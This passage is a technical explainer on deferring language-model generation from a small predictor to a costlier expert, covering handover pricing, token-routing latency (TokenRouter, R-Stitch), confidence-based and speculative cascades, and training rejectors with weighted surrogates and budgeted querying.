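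Operators who run both models on their own hardware avoid these per-request charges, but the expert still takes time to process text. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) fits that time as the sum of a fixed part, a part proportional to the number of new tokens, and a part that grows with both the number of new tokens and the length of the text before them. It uses this formula to compare ways of switching between two models during multi-step tasks. Processing input took 7.5 to 18 percent longer than with one model when each model kept its own stored results, and 31 to 54 percent longer when the system reprocessed the whole prompt at every switch.

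Long histories make this worse. On one workload in *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026), a system switched between separate models 1,925 times across conversational turns, and reprocessing the history after those switches more than tripled the total computation. Converting one model's stored results into a form that another can use may avoid some of this reprocessing. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) cites a conversion method that is 2.7 to 25 times as fast as processing the text again.

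Switching models can still be worthwhile without such methods. *Switchcraft* (2026) tests a policy of keeping a software agent's current model while it remains suitable. With caching taken into account, this policy cost 7.3 percent more than choosing a model anew each turn, because a cheap model with an empty cache can cost less than an expensive one with a full cache.

An expert model sometimes costs more to finish a task than to do all of it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Haiku 4.5 started each task, and Claude Opus 4.7 took over partway through with the full record of Haiku's work. The combined run cost $1.61 on average. Haiku's share was about $0.18, estimated from separate runs in which Opus abandoned the attempt and started again. Opus therefore cost about $1.43 to finish the task, compared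 with $0.72 to do the whole task alone. The combined system also solved fewer tasks than Opus alone, 69.2 percent compared with 79.2 percent.

For this pair, even the direction of the linear schedule is wrong, because the remainder costs more than a_1. One cause is that a coding agent resends its history at every step, so a long inherited record makes every later step more expensive. When Haiku replaced the record with a summary, the total fell to $0.75. A 20-token news summary would not have this problem because it needs only one request.

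The result also depends on the models. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, finishing cost about $0.32, compared with $0.47 when Sol did everything. But the pair solved only 67.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.7 percent for Sol alone.

### The time it takes to switch

Token-level deferral adds delays that list prices do not reflect. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured these delays in *TokenRouter* while building a server for systems that switch models within an answer. One test used R2R, the per-token router from the comparison with RelayGen, with Qwen3-0.6B as the small model and Qwen3-32B as the large one. The small model took 6.0 milliseconds to produce one token, and the large model took 27.9.

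R2R lets the small model produce each token first. If the router predicts that the token would change the course of the answer, the system discards it and the large model supplies a replacement. This happened after 35 percent of the small model's steps. Excluding any waiting, a finished token therefore takes an average of 6.0 + 0.35 × 27.9, or about 15.8 milliseconds, including 2.1 for discarded tokens. The small model runs for 6.0 milliseconds whether or not the system defers, so each deferral adds the large model's full 27.9 milliseconds, not just the difference between the two models' times.

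Real servers add waiting and bookkeeping. A server saves time by processing requests in batches, and standard software is designed for requests that stay with one model. When a request returns from the large model, the software treats it as new and searches for its stored results again. In a standard server that Fu and colleagues built for comparison, each small-model step took about 37 milliseconds. The model's computation accounted for 4.2 percent of this, while finding, locking and updating stored results took about 85 percent. TokenRouter avoids most of that work by pausing the request, keeping its stored results in place and adding the large model's token when it arrives.

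A request that reaches the large model just after a batch has started also has to wait up to another 27.9 milliseconds. TokenRouter reduces the average wait by holding requests briefly until enough have arrived to form a larger batch. This raised output from 297 to 372 tokens per second with eight simultaneous requests, but made no difference with one. The time an expert token adds therefore depends on how busy the server is, which a fixed schedule cannot represent.

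With four simultaneous requests, TokenRouter produced 2.01 to 64.15 times as many tokens per second as the better of the existing implementations. Some of those baselines were very slow, so the comparison with the large model alone is more useful for setting a price. Fu and colleagues made that comparison using the original models and tasks of four routing methods.

| Routing method | Large model alone, tokens per second | With TokenRouter, tokens per second | Large model alone, seconds per answer | With TokenRouter, seconds per answer |
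|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | 145.3 | 244.6 | 412.0 | 270.2 |
| CITER | 123.7 | 149.3 | 2.68 | 0.48 |
| Co-LLM | 134.8 | 76.0 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| R-Stitch | 150.4 | 140.6 | 360.8 | 151.3 |

Co-LLM and R-Stitch produced fewer tokens per second than the large model alone, even on a server designed for switching. They still finished each answer sooner, which implies that they saved time by writing shorter answers. A price per deferred token would not account for that saving.

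### When the expert is a person

Rayan and Tewari mention a person as a possible expert but do not test one. Mozannar and Sontag use human labels in one of their image experiments, where the person takes over the whole case. There seems to be no published study of partial deferral to people, so any price for it is a guess based on related work.

A person who finishes the ferry summary must first read the article and the text so far. Suppose the article has 400 words, and the person reads 250 words a minute and writes 25. Writing the whole 20-word summary takes 144 seconds, including 96 to read the article. Reading the article and the first 15 words of the summary, then writing the last five, takes about 112 seconds, which is 78 percent as long, compared with 25 percent under the linear schedule.

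The price can even rise with the handover point j. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) studies when a person should review a long piece of AI work, such as a literature review, and assumes that each later review costs more because the person has a longer draft to inspect. In that model the person gives feedback and the AI makes the changes, whereas in one-time deferral the person writes everything that remains. A handover therefore has a reading cost that rises with j and a writing cost that falls with j. For a news summary, writing probably takes longer per word than reading. For a mathematical proof or a contract, checking someone else's text may take longer than writing new text, and giving the person the task at the start would then cost least.

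Deferring single tokens to a person is even harder to justify. Each request interrupts them and may require them to reread the text. They could avoid this by watching the answer as it appears, but then the operator would pay for their time on every token, including those the predictor writes.

### Paying for an answer and then correcting it

All of these calculations assume that the system uses the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system incurs a fee before it sees the expert's answer, then applies a correction learned from earlier answers. The cost is the squared error of the corrected prediction plus the fee.

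Learning to correct an expert's answers can change which experts are worth their fee. Suppose the true value is either 0.3 or −0.3 and the system always predicts 0, giving a squared error of 0.09. An expert always reports the true value plus 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. Using the expert's answer unchanged reduces the error by 0.05, which doesn't justify a fee of 0.07. If the system has learned to subtract 0.2, the answer removes the entire error of 0.09 and is worth the fee.

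The system learns the correction only from expert answers it pays for. Early on, its corrections are poor and a useful expert can appear too expensive. If the system stops asking that expert, it never gets the data it needs to fix the error. Montreuil and colleagues counter this by favouring experts whose value is still uncertain and limiting the influence of the least reliable early observations.

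The researchers tested the method on the Jena weather data at six fees, from about 0.17 to 50 times that amount. As the fee rose, the share of forecasts sent to an expert fell from 96 to 0.1 percent. The method had the lowest average cost at every fee. At the lowest fee its cost was 3.711, compared with 4.022 for the best of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. At the highest fee the gap almost disappeared, because there were hardly any answers to correct. Most of the benefit seems to come from the correction, since another router given the same correction method performed equally well on three of the four data sets.

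The experts in these tests were forecasters that each supplied a single number, which a simple formula can adjust. If an expert supplied a summary instead, the predictor would have to process and edit the text to correct it, so the query price would have to include those extra tokens.

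## Deferring on the model's own confidence, without a trained rejector

To decide when to defer, a system needs the price of the remaining tokens and an estimate of how likely the predictor is to be wrong. The estimate that takes the least compute comes from the predictor's own next-token probabilities, and it is the baseline for any trained rejector. The system can turn those probabilities into a score and defer when the score passes a threshold.

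### Scoring one token

The simplest token score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token it chose. A token with probability 0.95 scores 0.05, one with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 scores 3.00.

Entropy is the sum, over the whole next-token distribution, of each token's probability times the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

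Suppose that after "because of a" in the ferry summary, the predictor gives "strike" and "crack" a probability of 0.5 each, and chooses "strike". The token score and the entropy are both 0.69. If it instead gives "strike" 0.5 and fifty other words 0.01 each, the token score is still 0.69, but the entropy rises to 2.65.

A high entropy score can reflect doubt about the facts or only about the wording. When the model is choosing between "strike" and "crack", one choice makes the summary false. An entropy threshold would still defer a case with fifty possible words first, even if most of those words were acceptable. Which score works better also depends on how the operator measures quality. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, explain that the highest token probability suits a loss that counts wrong tokens, while entropy suits a loss based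 on the logarithm of the correct token's probability.

### Scoring a whole output

For whole deferral, the system has to reduce all the token scores to one number by adding them, averaging them or taking a quantile. A quantile is the score a given fraction of the way up the list when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, so the 1.0 quantile is the score of the least likely token. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the minus sign, so its 0 quantile corresponds to the 1.0 quantile here.

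The next table compares three invented outputs. Each starts with two tokens of probability 0.5, and almost all the other tokens have probability 0.95. The last output also contains one token with probability 0.05.

| Output | Tokens | Sum | Mean | 0.8 quantile | 1.0 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Long | 20 | 2.31 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Long, with one very unlikely token | 20 | 5.25 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

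The short output and the ordinary long one follow the same pattern, but the sum ranks the long one as riskier because it has more tokens. The mean ranks the short one as riskier because it has fewer easy tokens to offset the uncertain opening. The mean also ranks the short output as riskier than the one with the very unlikely token. The sum ranks those two correctly, but it would give an ordinary output of 100 tokens a score of 6.41, higher than either.

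Gupta and colleagues found both forms of this length bias when FLAN-T5 Base, a small Google model, translated French into English and could defer to the larger FLAN-T5 Large. Using the sum led to deferring too many long translations, while using the mean led to deferring too many short ones. The small model gave later tokens higher probabilities on average than early ones, so short translations had worse mean scores.

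Length was still a useful signal, because the longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over. A reference rule that used the actual quality of both models' translations also deferred longer outputs more often, though this tendency was weaker than with the sum.

Length bias cannot affect Rayan and Tewari's travelling salesman task. Every tour has 50 cities, so the summed score is always 50 times the mean score, and both rank the tours identically.

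### Learning to combine the scores

To remedy this, Gupta and colleagues train a small neural network on several quantiles, the sum and the mean. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the training label is 1 if the large model is right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, the label is the difference in quality between the two models' outputs. The labels therefore contain information about the large model, which the scores do not.

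The table shows some of their results as percentage changes in the area under the deferral curve, compared with random deferral. Their curves plot quality instead of loss, so higher is better. In the last column, the network's inputs also include internal states from both models.

| Task | Sum | Mean | Least likely token | Learned | Learned, with internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −13.09 | +3.57 | −13.09 | +15.47 | +19.56 |
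| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.63 | −0.31 | −2.01 | +10.4 | +12.24 |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.67 | −5.16 | +7.09 | +5.16 | +4.98 |
| French to English translation | +2.82 | −0.99 | +2.82 | +2.99 | +2.89 |

The sum did much worse than random deferral on TriviaQA but was the best score on the Swahili questions, and no quantile worked well on every task. An operator who picks a score without testing it could therefore do worse than deferring at random. The learned combination was more consistent, although it did worse than the plain sum on the Swahili questions. Using the large model's internal states requires running part of that model on every input, even when the system doesn't defer.

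These experiments are from 2024 and used models with at most 11 billion parameters. Later work uses the model's confidence in single tokens within an answer, which avoids the length problem because it doesn't add up or average scores across tokens.

### Passing control in both directions

*R-Stitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to switch between two reasoning models as they solve maths problems. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, writes first. When its entropy exceeds a threshold, the system discards its token and the large model writes a replacement. The large model keeps writing until its own entropy falls to the threshold or below, when the small model resumes. Fu and colleagues describe the large model in R2R and Co-LLM as instead returning control after every token.

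To check whether entropy is a useful signal, Chen and colleagues looked at problems that the large model could solve and the small one could not. For each problem, they found the small model's first token that made the large model fail if it continued from there. Entropy just before these tokens was higher than average, so the signal often appears before the error. Only about 11 percent of the small model's tokens had an entropy above 0.1, and most had an entropy of zero, so the small model can write much of the text by itself.

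R-Stitch divides entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. The thresholds look tiny on this scale. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and only two plausible next tokens, a threshold of 0.02 means that R-Stitch switches to the large model once the less likely token's probability reaches about 6 percent. With a threshold of 0.001, it switches at about 0.16 percent.

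The next table gives results on the MATH benchmark with QwQ-32B as the large model and two limits on answer length. The small model alone scored 73.6 percent and took 4.6 seconds per problem.

| Method | Accuracy, 8k-token limit | Seconds | Accuracy, 16k-token limit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 87.5 | 178 | 94.0 | 250 |
| Threshold 0.001 | 91.2 | 95 | 94.0 | 172 |
| Threshold 0.02 | 89.8 | 43 | 90.6 | 80 |
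| Threshold 0.03 | 87.0 | 32 | 87.8 | 38 |

Chen and colleagues highlight a speedup of 4.1 times for QwQ-32B, measured with the 0.02 threshold and the 8k limit. At that setting, R-Stitch was more accurate than the large model on four of the five benchmarks. The 8k limit cuts off some of the large model's long solutions, and Chen and colleagues attribute the accuracy gains to R-Stitch's shorter ones. With the 16k limit, the same threshold reduced accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 3.4 to 6.7 points. R-Stitch was still much faster, but the claim that it loses almost no accuracy holds only for the strictest threshold or the 8k limit.

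Entropy outperformed a router that assigned tokens to the two models at random, so the savings don't come only from using the small model more. Chen and colleagues also trained R-Stitch+, in which a small network decides whether each token with an entropy above 0.001 needs the large model. With a 14-billion-parameter large model and the 16k limit, the 0.02 threshold lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 60.0 to 54.2 percent and cut the time per problem from 316 to 109 seconds. R-Stitch+ scored 59.1 percent in 121 seconds. Entropy therefore identifies many of the tokens that might need the large model, but a trained network can be much better at choosing among them.

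### Comparing both models' confidence

R-Stitch hands over to the large model when the small model is uncertain, without checking whether the large model is more certain. Narasimhan and colleagues study a rule that defers when the large model's highest token probability exceeds the small model's by more than α, which represents the cost of deferring.

Suppose the small model gives "strike" 0.5, "crack" 0.3 and "storm" 0.2, while the large model gives "crack" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. With α = 0.2, the system defers because 0.5 is less than 0.8 − 0.2. If the large model's highest probability were only 0.55, the system would keep the small model's token, even though the small model's probabilities are unchanged.

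Rayan and Tewari object that this comparison needs the large model's highest probability at every position, which the system can get only by running the large model, the computation that deferral should avoid. Their own rejector learns the large model's likely errors during training, and the system runs that model only when it defers. Narasimhan and colleagues accept this point for systems that generate one token at a time, and use the comparison there only to measure how much a better rule could gain.

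A speculative cascade borrows the draft-and-check procedure of speculative decoding. The small model drafts a block of, say, five tokens, and the large model can then compute its probabilities at all five positions in one parallel run. Each run can also supply the token after the block, so a 20-token summary needs only four runs of the large model if every draft is accepted. Querying the large model separately at each position would take twenty runs.

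Ordinary speculative decoding then accepts or rejects each drafted token so that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. It accepts a token with a probability equal to the large model's probability for it divided by the small model's, capped at 1. In the example, it accepts a drafted "strike" 20 percent of the time (0.1/0.5). After a rejection, it discards the rest of the block and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, here only "crack".

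A speculative cascade applies this test only at positions where the rule triggers deferral. Everywhere else it keeps the small model's token, even if the large model would have chosen differently. This avoids rejecting the small model's tokens where they are at least as good as the large model's.

Narasimhan and colleagues also derive a better penalty for deferring. Rejections slow the system down, so they multiply α by the probability that the test will reject the drafted token. That probability equals the total amount by which the large model's probabilities exceed the small model's, or 0.5 in the example. The penalty is therefore close to zero where the models nearly agree and grows as they differ more.

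They tested the method on XSUM, the news-summary dataset that Rayan and Tewari use, with T5-small drafting for T5-large. At the large model's level of quality, a token-by-token cascade based only on the small model's confidence ran at 0.93 times the speed of the large model alone. A looser form of speculative decoding, which accepts some tokens that the strict test would reject, ran at 1.10 times that speed, and the speculative cascade ran at 1.17 times. On English-to-German translation, the figures were 1.03, 1.61 and 1.79, and the improved charge raised the last of these to 1.95.

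### How far parallel scoring answers the objection

Parallel scoring makes the comparison practical, but the large model still has to process every token, including those that a good rejector would never send to it. Narasimhan and colleagues found that token-by-token cascades do better when the time limit is very short, because they run the large model only when they defer. *From Positionwise Confidence to Prefix Scheduling* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by using the drafter's confidence to skip some of the large model's checks. The system can skip only an unbroken run of tokens from the start of a block, so the large model must check every token after the first doubtful one, even if the drafter is confident about it.

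The saving also depends on how many drafted tokens the system keeps. In Chen and colleagues' tests with the 8k limit, ordinary speculative decoding made the 7-billion-parameter model slower on all five benchmarks, because the two models often disagreed and the system discarded many drafts. A speculative cascade would reject fewer tokens but would still have to run the large model on each block.

Parallel scoring requires an expert that returns probabilities for text it did not write. A language model on the operator's own hardware can do this, but a solver or a person cannot. Rayan and Tewari's objection still applies to solvers and people, and to any provider that charges for each request and every token it processes. Narasimhan and colleagues have largely answered it for two local models, where the main concern is time.

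### When the more confident model is wrong

Comparing the two models' highest probabilities shows which model is more certain, but not whether the drafted token is good. If the small model gives "strike" 0.85 and the large model gives "crack" 0.8, the comparison keeps "strike". Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, with the improved charge, the rule's expected loss at a position exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the sum of the two models' largest probability errors. If neither model is off by more than 0.1 for any token, the excess is at most 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weak when a model is confidently wrong.

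Their token-specific rule accepts a drafted token if the large model's probability for it is at least 1 − α times that of the large model's most probable token. With α = 0.2, "strike" would need a probability of at least 0.64, so a probability of 0.1 triggers a deferral. With T5-small and T5-large, this rule gave the best summaries of any method that took no longer than the large model. It also usually beat the comparison of highest probabilities when a 2-billion-parameter model drafted for a 27-billion-parameter one.

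*TriSpec* (2026) supports the same choice for very small drafters. With a single-layer drafter, rules that used the drafter's own probabilities lost considerable accuracy, even at a strict α = 0.05. The token-specific rule preserved accuracy better at α = 0.2 but added little speed, because the drafter rarely produced good tokens.

The token-specific rule also makes the output less random. As *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) points out, the rule doesn't reproduce the large model's behaviour even at α = 0, because it always accepts the large model's most probable token. In the original example, the small model drafts "crack" 30 percent of the time and the system accepts it. Otherwise the large model chooses the token, and it chooses "crack" 80 percent of the time, so the system writes "crack" 86 percent of the time overall. This loss of randomness may explain part of the rule's advantage on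 the summaries, where the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities. The advantage shrank when Narasimhan and colleagues made the sampling less random.

### What confidence leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate confidence score can lead to a handover in the wrong place. The next table uses invented figures and a query price of 0.01 for each expert token. In the ferry summary, the predictor is uncertain between "company" and "operator" at the third word, where either would do, and between "strike" and "crack" at the fifteenth.

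| Handover point | Predictor's highest probability | Expert's tokens | Reduction in loss | Query price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | **+0.04** |
| 21 (never) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule that hands over at the least certain token chooses point 3, the worst of the four options. The expert is hardly better than the predictor at choosing between "company" and "operator", so almost all of its benefit comes from the fifteenth word. Handing over at point 3 still incurs the cost of the twelve words in between. Comparing both models' confidence could show that the expert adds little at point 3, but not that a handover there costs three times as much as one at point 15.

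This mistake is probably common. If other models, like FLAN-T5 Base, are least certain near the start of an output, the least certain token will often come early, when the expert would have the most text left to write. This would help explain why Rayan and Tewari's one-time confidence rules did worse than random deferral, although their token-level versions did well. A token-level rule that defers unnecessarily at the third word wastes only one expert token, and the predictor can then continue until the fifteenth.

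## Training a rejector to choose one handover point

Low confidence can show where the predictor is uncertain, but the best handover point also depends on how well the expert would finish the text and how much it would charge. Rayan and Tewari train a rejector to account for all three. For each training example, the expert finishes the output from several different points, and each result gets a total cost. The rejector, a small network, learns to predict which point will have the lowest total cost. In use, it must choose before the expert writes anything.

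### The loss for a single handover

If the rejector chooses handover point j, the output keeps the predictor's first j − 1 tokens and the expert writes the rest. The one-time loss at that point is

T_j = (loss on the predictor's first j − 1 tokens) + (cost of the expert writing the rest).

The second part covers the expert's errors and the query price a_j. The first part is zero at j = 1, where the predictor contributes nothing, and the second is zero at j = L+1, where the expert contributes nothing.

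For a tour, the two parts are easy to separate because the total distance is the predictor's stretch plus the expert's. But a summary's ROUGE-1 score depends on the whole text, so Rayan and Tewari join the two pieces, score the complete summary and add a_j. The totals in the worked example have this form.

The best rejector chooses the handover point with the lowest expected total loss for each input. As in whole deferral, the loss jumps whenever the choice changes, so training needs a surrogate loss.

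### Turning totals into training weights

The rejector gives each allowed handover point a score, g_j, and chooses the point with the highest one. During training, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(g_j) / Σ exp(g_k), where the sum runs over all allowed points.

The surrogate then takes three steps for each training example:

1. Find the largest total over the allowed points, T_max.
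2. Give each point the weight w_j = T_max − T_j.
3. Minimise the weighted cross-entropy, −Σ w_j log p_j.

The subtraction turns costs into rewards that a classifier can learn from. It doesn't change which point is best, because the point with the lowest total gets the highest weight. The table applies the subtraction to the earlier example, with a_1 = 0.20.

| Handover point | Total | Weight | Target probability |
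|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 21 (never) | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Weighted cross-entropy is lowest when each point's probability equals its share of the total weight. The weights add up to 0.12, so the target probability for point 6 is 0.05/0.12, or about 0.42.

A point gets a high weight when the predictor's opening is good and the expert can finish the text at low cost. Handing over at point 1 produces as good a summary as handing over at point 6, but the expert's cost is 0.05 higher, so point 1 gets no weight. At point 16 the expert's cost is low, but the predictor has already made mistakes that the expert cannot undo.

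Training an ordinary classifier on the best point for each article would be simpler, but the weights work better when articles that look alike have different best points. Suppose the rejector can choose only between point 6 and never deferring, and it can't distinguish two kinds of article. For 60 percent of the articles, the totals are 0.75 at point 6 and 0.76 for never deferring. For the other 40 percent, they are 0.95 and 0.70. The ordinary classifier would choose point 6 because it is best more often, giving an average total of 0.83. The average weights are 0.006 for point 6 and 0.10 for never deferring, so the surrogate favours never deferring, which gives an average total of about 0.74.

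### Why the largest total matters

Subtracting the totals from any number larger than 0.80 would also preserve their order. No total in this example can exceed 1.20, the sum of the worst possible loss and the full query price. Using 1.20 instead of 0.80 gives weights between 0.40 and 0.45 and target probabilities between 0.19 and 0.21. Point 6's lead over point 11 shrinks from about 8 percentage points to half a percentage point. Adding the same amount to every weight pulls the network towards treating all points alike, so it makes sense to add as little as possible.

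One very bad point has a similar effect. If never deferring had a total of 1.00 instead of 0.78, the weights would be 0.20, 0.25, 0.24, 0.21 and 0. Point 6's share of the total weight would be only about one percentage point larger than point 11's. The weights would add up to 0.90 instead of 0.12, so this article would have 7.5 times as much influence on training. That is partly desirable, since a wrong choice is worse here, but most of the influence would teach the rejector to defer somewhere rather than help it choose where.

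### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Rayan and Tewari prove that this surrogate is consistent for a fixed predictor if the losses and deferral costs are bounded and at least two allowed points have totals that differ by more than some positive Δ. If every total were the same, all the weights would be zero and the rejector would learn nothing from the example, but no choice could be wrong either. The condition on the totals is therefore mild, and the query price alone will usually make them differ.

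The proof bounds the excess one-time loss for this predictor. With m allowed points and no total above B, the bound is

excess one-time loss ≤ (m − 1) × B × Γ(surrogate excess / Δ).

For cross-entropy, Γ(z) is close to √(2z) when z is small. If B = 1.20, Δ = 0.05 and the surrogate excess is 0.0001, the bound on the excess loss is about 0.30 with five handover points. With all 21, the bound is about 1.52, which is more than the largest possible total, so it guarantees nothing.

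Much of this looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces the sum of the weights with its largest possible value in one place and its smallest in another. Because Γ is concave, using the largest value in both places is also valid. This gives a bound of about √(2(m − 1) × B × surrogate excess), or 0.03 for five points and 0.07 for 21, which doesn't depend on Δ. Rayan and Tewari don't state this version. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bound for an older multi-expert loss also grows with the square root of the number of experts.

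Extra points also make it harder to learn from limited data. Rayan and Tewari's bound for a finite training set contains a term proportional to (m − 1)/√n, where n is the number of examples. Going from five points to 21 makes this term five times as large, and offsetting that increase would take 25 times as many examples. Like the earlier bounds, this one describes the worst case.

The theorem also covers mean absolute error, which replaces −log p_j with 1 − p_j. In the example, this loss is lowest when all the probability is on point 6. Training can stall if the network starts with almost no probability on the good points, because small changes to their scores then barely change the loss. Only the cross-entropy version is convex, which makes training easier, although Rayan and Tewari describe both versions as convex. With two points, the mean absolute error is an S-shaped function of the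 difference between their scores.

### Handover points as separate experts

Choosing a handover point is equivalent to choosing among many experts. Each point j acts as an expert whose answer is the predictor's first j − 1 tokens followed by the real expert's completion. Point L+1 is the predictor alone. The one-time loss is then the cost of whichever expert the rejector chooses, as in ordinary deferral to several experts.

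These experts are unusually similar, though. Suppose the expert for the ferry summary is a language model that always writes its most probable next word. If its summary starts with the same fourteen words as the predictor's, it will produce the same summary from any of the first fifteen handover points, and only the deferral cost will differ. Point 15 has the lowest cost under the linear schedule, so the rejector gains nothing from having the other fourteen as options.

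Rayan and Tewari cite earlier work in which accuracy levelled off as a system gained more experts. They therefore let the operator restrict the rejector to a set of handover points spaced across the output. The loss and the surrogate include only those points but are otherwise unchanged.

### How many points to allow

Rayan and Tewari tested sets of different sizes on both tasks. The table gives some of their results, including those for the whole-output rejector, which has only two points. Standard deviations over five runs are in brackets.

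| Task | Allowed points | AUDC | Improvement over random, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tours | 2 | 307.88 (8.73) | −0.58 (2.02) |
| Tours | 5 | 287.37 (7.67) | 6.13 (1.68) |
| Tours | 10 | 277.44 (10.59) | 9.38 (2.54) |
| Tours | 20 | 273.34 (11.13) | 10.74 (2.34) |
| Tours | 30 | 271.10 (9.77) | 11.45 (2.16) |
| Tours | 45 | 270.92 (10.67) | 11.52 (2.41) |
| Tours | 51 (all) | 272.64 (9.11) | 10.95 (2.06) |
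| Summaries | 2 | 1434.23 (21.57) | −0.11 (3.81) |
| Summaries | 3 | 1412.16 (26.70) | 1.54 (0.88) |
| Summaries | 4 | 1398.39 (25.51) | 2.50 (0.80) |
| Summaries | 5 | 1407.01 (19.33) | 1.89 (0.43) |
| Summaries | 10 | 1407.96 (19.47) | 1.83 (0.34) |
| Summaries | 21 (all) | 1417.50 (26.37) | 1.17 (0.68) |

The best result for tours used 45 of the 51 possible handover points. Its AUDC was only 1.72 lower than with all 51, and the standard deviations are around 10, so there is no real evidence that removing six points helped. Ten points achieve about four-fifths of the best improvement, and 30 do about as well as 45.

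For summaries, four points gave the best result, and using all 21 roughly halved the improvement. The gap of 1.33 percentage points is larger than either standard deviation, so a coarse set probably helps here. However, Rayan and Tewari tried nine sizes and used the best one in their main comparison. They seem to have chosen it from the same test results, in which case some of its lead is probably luck. An operator should choose the number of points using separate validation data.

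The two tasks may differ because ROUGE-1 is a noisy guide to the best handover point. Moving the handover point by one token often adds or removes one matching word, and that match can depend more on the wording of the reference than on the quality of the summary. Tour length measures the actual objective, so small differences between neighbouring points are more informative.

### Paying for the training data

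To compute the weights, the system needs an expert completion from every allowed handover point of every training example, except the option of never deferring. Rayan and Tewari trained their summary rejector on 2,400 examples. Allowing all 21 points requires up to 20 completions per example, or 48,000 in total, while allowing four requires at most 7,200. Preparing the completions took a couple of hours. Training the rejector, a very small network with one hidden layer of eight units, took a couple of minutes.

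T5-base is cheap to run, but a commercial expert might not be. At GPT-6 Sol's rates, with 500-token articles and 20-token summaries, the 48,000 completions would cost about $54 without caching, as much as roughly 45,000 complete summaries. If the trained rejector saved a tenth of the price of a complete summary on each article, it would recover that cost after about 450,000 articles. Caching the articles would reduce the cost to about $13, before any storage charge. Using four handover points would reduce it to about $8, even without caching.

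Longer outputs require far more expert tokens, because both the number of completions and their average length grow. A single training example with a 1,000-token answer would require about 500,000 expert tokens with a handover point at every token, compared with about 2,000 with four evenly spaced points.

If the expert is a language model that always writes its most probable next token, the system doesn't need to request a separate completion from every point. If the expert's completion from point 1 matches the predictor's draft for the first fourteen tokens, the same completion also covers points 2 to 15. The system needs a new completion only after the two texts diverge. Rayan and Tewari don't describe this shortcut, and it wouldn't work for an expert that samples its tokens at random.

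The full set is impractical to collect when the expert is a person. At the reading and writing speeds assumed earlier, finishing 2,400 summaries from 20 points each would take about 1,650 hours. Each summary's 20 completions would also need 20 different people, because anyone who had finished one would remember the article and their own wording.

### Asking for one completion per example

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce the training cost for systems with several experts. Their method knows the correct answer to each training example and decides which expert's answer is worth paying for. It starts with a collection of candidate routers (rejectors that choose among several experts) and processes the examples one at a time:

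1. It picks one expert at random, with equal chances for all of them.
2. It measures how much the surviving candidates disagree about that expert on this example. The largest difference between their losses, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes the probability of querying the expert.
3. If it queries the expert, it gives the result extra weight to make up for the queries it skipped. With four experts and a query probability of one half, the chance of getting this result was one in eight, so the result counts eight times.
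4. It discards any candidate whose loss so far is clearly worse than the best one's.

The extra weight keeps the estimated losses correct on average. As the candidates come to agree, the method queries the experts less often.

DeSalvo and colleagues tested this on ten standard classification datasets, with one simulated expert for each class. Each expert was always right about its own class and guessed at random on the others. The method was about as accurate as querying every expert on every example, but it used less than 40 percent as many queries on two-class data and less than 30 percent on data with more classes. With many experts, most of the reduction comes from the limit of one query per example. On the dataset with 26 classes, that limit alone keeps the number of queries below 4 percent of what querying every expert would take.

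Applying the method to handover points is an inference, because the experiments involved neither text nor partial answers. It would need at most 2,400 completions instead of 48,000. Rayan and Tewari's weights couldn't be used unchanged, since finding T_max requires the totals at all the points. DeSalvo and colleagues subtract each cost from a fixed maximum of 1, so they need only the cost of the expert they query. The drawback is that a fixed maximum makes the target probabilities flatter.

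Sampling one point at a time also adds noise. With 21 equally likely points, each completion would count at least 21 times, so a few unusual articles could have a large effect. The method's error bound is proportional to the number of experts (here, handover points) plus one, divided by roughly the square root of the number of examples. Using 21 points would therefore take about 19 times as many examples as using four to get the same guarantee. A coarse set of points is still useful with budgeted querying for this reason.

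The theoretical limit on the number of queries assumes that at least one expert has zero cost on every example. Summaries don't meet this condition, because even the lowest possible loss in Rayan and Tewari's test averages about 0.61. The limit of one query per example would still apply, but the theory wouldn't guarantee fewer queries than that.

### The draft that the rejector reads

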